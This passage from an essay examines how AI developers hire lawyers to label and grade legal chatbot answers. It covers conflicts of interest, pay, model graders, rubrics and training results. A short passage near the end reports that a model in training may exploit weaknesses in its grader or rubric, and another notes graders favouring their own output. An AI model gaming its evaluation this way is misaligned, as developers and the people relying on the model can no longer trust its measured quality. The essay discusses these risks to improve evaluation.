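Former employers as well as clients may object. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Foody, talking about Goldman Sachs, says that businesses don't want to give AI developers the data to automate their work, so developers need contractors who used to work at those businesses. If law firms feel the same way, a former associate would be selling knowledge that her old firm has refused to share. She is free to use her general skill, but she may not be free to use the firm's templates or its clients' documents.

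Conflicts of interest are hard to check because, according to CBS News, job postings usually don't name the developer. A lawyer whose firm is suing an AI company might help train that company's model without knowing it. She probably isn't acting as the company's lawyer, since she gives it no legal advice. But the Model Rules also cover conflicts between a client's interests and the lawyer's own, and a regular income from the client's opponent could well create one. Even if she learns who the developer is, her nondisclosure agreement may prevent her from telling her firm enough to decide whether there is a conflict.

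A brief search found only general bar association guidance on second jobs, though guidance on this kind of work may exist. In *Attorney Professional Forum*, a New York State Bar Association advice column, a law-firm lawyer asks whether she may work in restaurants at night. She is worried because she has read about an attorney sanctioned for moonlighting as a document reviewer for another company. Annotating AI answers is more like document review than restaurant work, so a lawyer employed by a firm would be wise to ask the firm first.

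Many lawyers might want to do this work. Bloomberg Law's *As Lawyers Embrace the Side Hustle, How Should Firms Respond?* (2024) cites a survey in which one in five respondents had or wanted a side job. But Mercor asks its employment lawyers for at least 15 hours a week and ideally 40 or more, which few associates at a busy firm could manage. It also accepts inactive licences. These terms favour lawyers who are retired, between jobs or working part-time, and a developer may not know how far their judgments differ from those of lawyers with a full caseload. The law-firm volunteers in *JudgmentBench* avoided the permission problem because they took part through their firms' pro bono programmes.

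Nondisclosure agreements are standard, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) calls Mercor's "hefty". A lawyer who finds that a chatbot gives tenants dangerous advice can report it to the vendor but may not be allowed to warn anyone else.

Even if a lawyer keeps her work secret, the vendor's systems can be breached, as Mercor's were in 2026. If she has uploaded a thinly disguised case file, a similar breach could expose her client, and she would have to explain why the vendor had the file.

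### Working conditions

Contractors in the Texas case *White v. Mercor* say that Mercor wrongly classifies lawyers, doctors and engineers as independent contractors. According to Infobae, they allege that the company sets their rates, controls their hours and has deducted hours before paying them. They also allege that it monitors their screens with a program called Insightful. This would create another confidentiality risk for lawyers, because a program that captured the whole screen could record a client's email open in another window.

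These are allegations, and Mercor asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration. The court issued an order in November 2026, but its text was not yet public when Posada wrote his essay. In a separate California case, Scale AI and other defendants, who deny breaking the law, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. Up to about $4.2 million would go to the workers' attorneys. The judge had not given final approval by mid-November.

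Working conditions can affect the quality of the labels. The communications specialist interviewed by bianet said the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she lost her pay for any task that exceeded the limit. A lawyer under the same rule would have a financial reason not to look up a doubtful citation.

Fixed fees create a milder version of the same incentive. aitrainer.work's *Lawyers*, a repost of a Mercor job, offers $120 per task for reviewing AI-written briefs, clauses and case summaries. A lawyer who finishes in an hour earns a specialist's rate. If she spends three hours reading the cases, she earns $40 an hour, DataAnnotation's starting rate for experts. A developer that pays by the task should check whether the fastest lawyers miss more errors.

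### Influence over the tools, or help in replacing lawyers

Some lawyers see the work as a way to stay employable. Jessica Crutcher, a US attorney who trains models through Mercor, told Business Insider that it lets her stay relevant, according to El HuffPost. Brett Brosseit, a lawyer and teacher in Florida who works for Handshake, told CBS News that learning how AI learns will better equip him as his profession changes. The pay also matters. One Mercor contractor told Advisor Perspectives that they would never earn as much again.

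A more pessimistic view is that lawyers are selling the knowledge that makes clients need them, since every error they find helps the developer build a model that makes fewer. This may happen quickly. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for the vendor Surge AI, told Fast Company that he writes problems he believes no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. Models may take longer to master legal work, because much of it has no answer that software can check. Charley Kelsey, another lawyer quoted by El HuffPost, points out that a model can't calm a worried client or argue a case before a judge.

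Both views tend to exaggerate what one lawyer can do. If she refuses the work, the vendor can probably find someone else, so her refusal won't save anyone's job. If she accepts, she has little influence because her choices join thousands of others and the developer decides which to use. Lawyers as a group could have real influence, for instance by insisting that a model ask where a tenant lives before it advises him, but nondisclosure agreements make it hard for them to agree on anything.

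A tenant who can't afford a lawyer gains if a chatbot stops telling him that he can safely withhold rent, and no housing lawyer loses a fee. But a lawyer who teaches a model to review merger agreements is more likely to reduce demand for her own work.

She also can't count on the pay. Infobae reports that a designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

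## Making a small amount of lawyers' time go further

A developer that pays lawyers $125 an hour can't have them read every answer its chatbot gives, so it has to leave some of the work to models. A lawyer can write a rubric for a model grader to apply, or decide a few points of law that software then uses to build many tests. She can also read only the answers that models can't settle, or correct labels that a model has drafted. All of these methods save time, but errors can go unnoticed because she no longer sees most of the answers.

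### Having a model apply the rubric

The lawyer supplies a rubric and her own verdicts on a sample of answers. The developer runs the grader on the same sample, rewrites the criteria or the grader's instructions where its verdicts differ from hers, and then uses the grader to score the remaining answers.

Using a model to check work against criteria written by professionals is very cheap. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) had models check reports on physics, chemistry, finance and consulting in this way, and its preferred grader cost $0.70 for roughly 3,700 verdicts. At that rate, checking the 17 criteria in a typical PRBench legal rubric would cost about a third of a cent, while a lawyer working at the median speed in *JudgmentBench* would cost $9.85.

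Studies of graders in law give mixed results. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), nine people who had passed China's legal qualification exam scored simulated mediations, three to each measure. Their agreement with each other, measured by average kappa, was 0.344 on the parties' satisfaction and 0.613 on the risk of litigation. Models agreed with the experts' majority verdict about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but this comparison favours the models because a majority verdict of three is less erratic than a single expert's.

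In *AppellateGen* (2026), which tests models on writing appeal judgments, four legal experts checked a grader on 50 cases. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.77 for consistency with the verdict, but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts. A developer could probably use such a grader to compare models, but shouldn't rely on it to catch a misstated fact.

Graders and lawyers can also rank models differently. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), which used 50 legal questions, the grader ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first and the lawyer ranked it second, though both ranked Llama 3 70B last. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared a grader with the real examining committee for a Polish legal exam and concluded that the grader did badly. By contrast, *BriefMe* (2025), on US legal briefs, found the grader's ratings more reliable than the experts'.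 However, one of the paper's authors made that judgement, so a lawyer from outside the project should repeat the check.

A grader that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other may still not be very good. In PRBench, the best grader matched the experts, but the experts' kappa with each other was only 0.59. In ProfBench, the experts' kappa was 0.91, and the models clearly fell short of the experts. Perhaps models look equal to lawyers partly because lawyers apply legal criteria inconsistently.

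Better arithmetic can get more out of the same criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* reduces the credit for a criterion when the answer probably fails another on which it depends. Suppose a grader is 90% sure that an answer explains how the tenant can countersue, but only 50% sure that it establishes that he lives in New York. If the second criterion is a strong prerequisite for the first, the method keeps only 20% of the credit when the prerequisite fails:

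credit = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54

A small model trained with this method scored 75.2 on the Chinese legal benchmark PLawBench, compared with 68.4 when the points were simply added up. Withholding all credit whenever a prerequisite failed resulted in a score of 65.0, probably because graders often misjudge whether it failed. The gain required no new criteria, but someone still has to decide which criteria depend on which.

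### Having a model write the rubric

A developer could save more time by having the model write the rubric too. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Each grader judged the pairs without a rubric, with one it had written and with one written by human annotators. The table covers four of the seven graders and shows how often each picked the better answer.

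| Grader | Human rubric | Own rubric | Difference, in points | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |

Zhang and colleagues call this a 27% gap, but they mean percentage points. For Gemini 3 Flash, the relative improvement is 47%.

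The pairs come from five categories (chat, instruction-following, science, coding and safety), none of them legal. Zhang and colleagues also kept pairs likely to mislead a grader, such as those where the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. That is why some graders did worse than chance, and the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

One example closely resembles the rent question. A user asks what the savings will be on 120000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required a request for the rate, while the model-written one checked the arithmetic for whatever rate was assumed. The grader therefore accepted an answer based on a guessed rate and rejected one that included a request for it. A model-written rubric for the rent question could go wrong in the same way, by checking how well an answer explains New York law without checking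 whether the tenant lives there.

Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at around 57% when it used more computation to write more rubrics for each question, but rose to 75% with just two human criteria.

Even with the human-written rubric, graders chose the wrong answer in at least 15% of pairs. Sometimes a grader noticed that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because it explained things better. Such a grader might prefer the thorough reply that falsely promises the tenant he can't lose his home.

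A model used as a grader may also favour its own work. Wang and colleagues measured this in *ProfBench*, which doesn't cover law either. They tested it for answers, not for rubrics, and their results are mixed. At its medium setting, o3 scored all three models' answers higher than the experts did, by 3.0 percentage points for its own, 1.5 for Grok 4's and 0.8 for DeepSeek R1's. But relative to the experts, Grok 4 graded DeepSeek R1's answers most generously, and DeepSeek R1 graded Grok 4's least harshly.

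The evidence about self-written rubrics comes from a remark by Wang and colleagues about a different benchmark, DeepResearch-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the benchmark's criteria and reference answers, then scored over 97% of the maximum. This result doesn't show whether the criteria or the reference answers helped it more.

A compromise is to have experts write general standards once and let models apply them to every question. For their Chinese reward models, Cai and colleagues had legal experts list what a good answer needs and compare models' answers with reference answers to find anything missing. Software then did the scoring. When the resulting reward model chose among answers from five models, its choices scored 66.3 on coverage of facts and law, while the five models averaged 49.6. But the answers chosen by Skywork-Qwen, a general reward model that didn't use the experts' list, scored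 68.0.

### Building many tests from one finding

A developer can also expand a lawyer's finding into a larger set of tests, as OpenAI has done with findings about images. Changing a detail can change the right legal answer, so the lawyer should write her answers for legal situations instead of individual prompts.

For questions about New York's housing vouchers, a lawyer might describe a landlord with forty flats, one who lives in half of a two-family house, and one who doesn't say where his building is. She writes down the right answer for each, the reason for it and any facts that would change it. A model then phrases each situation in 50 ways, and the developer runs each prompt ten times. That gives 1,500 replies for a model grader to compare with her three answers.

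The 1,500 replies still test only three points of law, so a 99% pass rate wouldn't mean that the chatbot gets 99% of housing law right. The model may also change the legal question by accident. If it adds, for realism, that the landlord's daughter lives downstairs, the exemption for some small buildings occupied by the owner's family might apply. The lawyer's answer would then be wrong for that prompt, and the chatbot would fail the test for a correct reply. She should therefore read a sample of the new prompts, particularly those that add facts.

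*Autodata* (2026) creates training tasks without starting from a lawyer's finding. One agent extracts facts and holdings from court opinions and other public legal documents. Another uses them to write a realistic question and a weighted rubric. A third decides whether the task is good enough for training, partly based on how models perform on it. Lawyers contribute only through the final evaluation, in which the researchers test the trained model on PRBench, whose rubrics lawyers wrote.

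This method could produce far more tasks than any group of lawyers. But a question can separate strong models from weak ones and still have a wrong answer key. For example, if a later court overruled the opinion behind the question, the rubric could reward the old rule.

### Sending lawyers only some of the answers

A developer can also have models screen every answer and send lawyers only those that look disputed or dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has given 10,000 answers about rent, of which 500 could lead to a tenant losing his home. Each of two model graders flags 80% of the dangerous answers and 10% of the safe ones, and a lawyer reads any answer that either grader flags.

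| | Graders miss different answers | Graders miss the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers a lawyer reads | 480 | 400 |
| Dangerous answers nobody reads | 20 | 100 |
| Safe answers a lawyer reads | 1,805 | 1,805 |

If the graders' errors are independent, lawyers read 2,285 answers instead of 10,000, which takes 180 hours instead of 788 at 4.73 minutes each. If both graders miss the same dangerous answers, the second finds no more of them than the first. In that case, a developer that sent lawyers only the answers on which the graders disagreed would show them no dangerous answers.

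The developer can check for this by giving lawyers a random sample of the answers that both graders cleared. If 100 of those answers are dangerous, a sample of 300 has a 98% chance of including at least one, and the lawyers need about 24 hours to read it. The check works only if the lawyers recognise a dangerous answer.

In a similar check in Floro and colleagues' study of French judgments, both lawyers agreed with nearly all of o3's rejections. But a sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of a few percent, which would matter if the errors were about eviction.

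Sending lawyers every answer on certain subjects, such as eviction and court deadlines, doesn't rely on graders to judge each answer. But a list of subjects can omit some that don't seem risky. New York's chatbot incorrectly answered an ordinary question about whether landlords must accept tenants on rental assistance, a subject a developer might not have listed.

Wang and colleagues used a cheaper kind of routing that involved no people. Their grader reasoned at length about physics, chemistry and style, and only briefly about everything else. It matched the best commercial grader's overall score at under 2% of the cost. But they chose this division after seeing which setting did better on the same data, so it may work less well on other data.

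### Correcting a model's draft

In the last arrangement, a model proposes a label, a rubric or a corrected answer, and the lawyer accepts or changes it. *LAMUS* (2026), for example, uses language models to build a large collection of labelled arguments from US court decisions. This saves time only if checking a draft is quicker than working from scratch.

Editing a machine-drafted rubric may not save a lawyer time. In *RubricBench*, the drafting method OpenRubric produced an average of 15.4 criteria per question, and about 11 of them matched nothing in the human rubric. It also missed just over half of the human criteria. A lawyer who agreed with the human annotators would have to delete most of the draft and add several criteria. Some of the unmatched criteria may have been useful points that the annotators overlooked, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem.

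A developer can give the model some of the lawyer's earlier work as a guide. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tried this with human rights cases, giving three older models an expert's assessments of four cases and then having them assess a fifth. With ten cases in total, the study could detect only large improvements.

The main danger is that a lawyer will accept a plausible draft without checking it. Pinsent Masons sent a court a nonexistent insolvency rule because nobody looked it up, and a paid annotator with hundreds of drafts to get through is under similar pressure. Drafts may also make lawyers seem to agree more than they do. If two lawyers correct the same draft and both leave a mistake in it, they will appear to agree on that point. *ProfBench* avoided the problem by banning language models at every stage of annotation.

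A developer that uses drafts could plant known errors in some of them and count how many the lawyers correct. It should also have lawyers label some answers without a draft. If they call 8% of answers dangerous without a draft but only 3% when the draft label is "safe", the draft is influencing them.

### What lawyers' data has done for trained models

Even good labels are worth buying only if they improve the model. The companies that report the largest improvements sell training data, training services or legal AI.

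Mercor's main evidence comes from *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 long tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. A model has to navigate files and use several applications, as a professional would. When the benchmark appeared, Gemini 3 Flash had the best score on the 160 law tasks, 25.9%.

*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes training an open-source model on fewer than 1,000 of Mercor's expert-labelled tasks. The share of tasks the model completed at the first attempt nearly doubled overall and tripled in corporate law. A month later, a model from Applied Compute led the corporate law ranking, according to *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). Applied Compute had trained it on almost 2,000 cases, starting from the open-weight model GLM 4.7.

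These results are impressive for so little data, but they don't show that the lawyers' knowledge caused the gains. Mercor supplied both the training tasks and the test, so the model may have learned how Mercor's tasks work, including how to search the files and use the tools. A fair comparison would require training a second copy on the same number of tasks written by non-lawyers or by a model. In September, Mercor (2026) said it had reproduced the gains with public training software and released the script and the model's weights, so outsiders can now check whether the result holds.

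Harvey reports a similar gain for Tenet, a model it trained from the open-weight Kimi K3. Harvey says the training tasks resemble real assignments, with instructions written as requests from a partner. Fireworks, whose training service Harvey used, says Tenet completes almost twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on a part of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark that was kept out of its training. But Harvey trained Tenet on a mixture of synthetic data, public legal data and human expert data, according to ZenML's *Post-Training Open-Weight Models for Long-Horizon Legal Agent Tasks* (2026), so the gain can't be credited to lawyers alone.

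Completing "almost twice as many" tasks can also reflect a fairly small improvement, because a model completes one of Harvey's tasks only if it meets every requirement. Suppose each task has 30 independent requirements. A model that meets each requirement 92.6% of the time completes 10% of the tasks, and one that meets each 94.8% of the time completes 20%. Clients may still care about the difference, since a contract with one missing clause can be useless.

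Academic experiments are smaller and tell us even less about lawyers' own contribution.

| Experiment | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, rewarded for covering the legal issues in a case | Same model before training | 4.77, up from 4.02 |
| Gemma-3-4B, rewarded only for the right final order | Same model before training | 4.31, up from 4.02 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on preferences about legal consultations | Same model before training | Up 4.47 points on ROUGE-L |
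| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on the same preferences | Same model before training | Up 5.56 points on ROUGE-L |

The Gemma results come from *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. Rewarding the reasoning raised the model's score almost to the 4.82 of a model nearly seven times its size. It also produced more correct final orders than rewarding only the final order did. This is good evidence that detailed legal criteria help, whoever writes them. However, a model grader supplied the rewards in both cases, so some of the gain may come from learning what that grader scores highly.

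The Qwen results in *From Query to Counsel* (2026) are harder to interpret because ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer. It would score "you may withhold rent" and "you may not withhold rent" as nearly identical.

None of these gains show whether a model behaves more lawfully. Fireworks reports no significant decline on tests of legal knowledge, which is reassuring about skill but doesn't show whether Tenet would help a landlord get round the voucher rule. A model that has become better at drafting might give that help more competently. In LexRubric, an earlier Kimi model had the best overall score but a poor one for ethics and safety, so developers have to measure ethics and safety separately.

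*RubricBench* suggests that human-written criteria may be especially valuable for safety. On its roughly 80 safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer 25% of the time with its own criteria and 91% with human ones. The human criteria stated when a model should refuse, which the model-written ones often left out. This result is about graders, and it doesn't show that a model trained with the human criteria would refuse the right requests.

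Fixing one fault in a test can create another. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, say that the revised benchmark no longer rewards noncommittal answers. This makes sense for corporate work where the files contain the facts. A chatbot trained the same way on housing questions might stop telling tenants that the answer depends on where they live.

### Whether stronger models will still need lawyers

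The argument for doing without lawyers is that general models soon overtake specialised ones. Harvey and OpenAI built a model for case law whose answers lawyers reportedly preferred by a wide margin. But by mid-2025, according to Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat*, general reasoning models were beating Harvey's fine-tuned legal model on Harvey's own benchmark. Mercor now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on APEX-Agents. That figure covers all three professions, and Mercor has revised the benchmark, so it isn't directly comparable with the 25.9% for law in January. Still, progress has clearly been fast, and a developer that buys 2,000 legal tasks may stay ahead for only months.

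This doesn't show that the data was unnecessary. AI developers are Mercor's customers, and general models may have improved partly because their developers bought similar tasks.

Stronger models also produce work that takes longer to judge. Each *ProfBench* task took a professional 10 to 20 hours, including writing the question and its criteria and marking three reports. At $125 an hour, that would cost $1,250 to $2,500. Applied Compute points out that legal work can be fluent and mostly correct yet fail because it overlooks one document. The company had its grader score everything three times and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces random errors but not an error the grader makes every time.

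A capable model in training may even exploit such errors. Harvey warns that it can exploit weaknesses in the grader, the rubric or the software around them. Replacing lawyers with a second model helps only if that model has different weaknesses. The seven graders in *RubricBench* came from four developers, and all seven did much better with human criteria than with their own. But the gap was smallest for Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models may eventually close it. They would have to close it on legal questions before a developer could safely let them write the rubrics.

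As models improve, it becomes wasteful for lawyers to read answers at random in search of mistakes. At $9.85 an answer, finding one serious error costs about $200 if one answer in 20 contains one, and nearly $10,000 if only one in 1,000 does. When errors are that rare, a developer would do better to pay lawyers to write criteria and difficult prompts, while still having them review a small random sample to check that serious errors remain rare.
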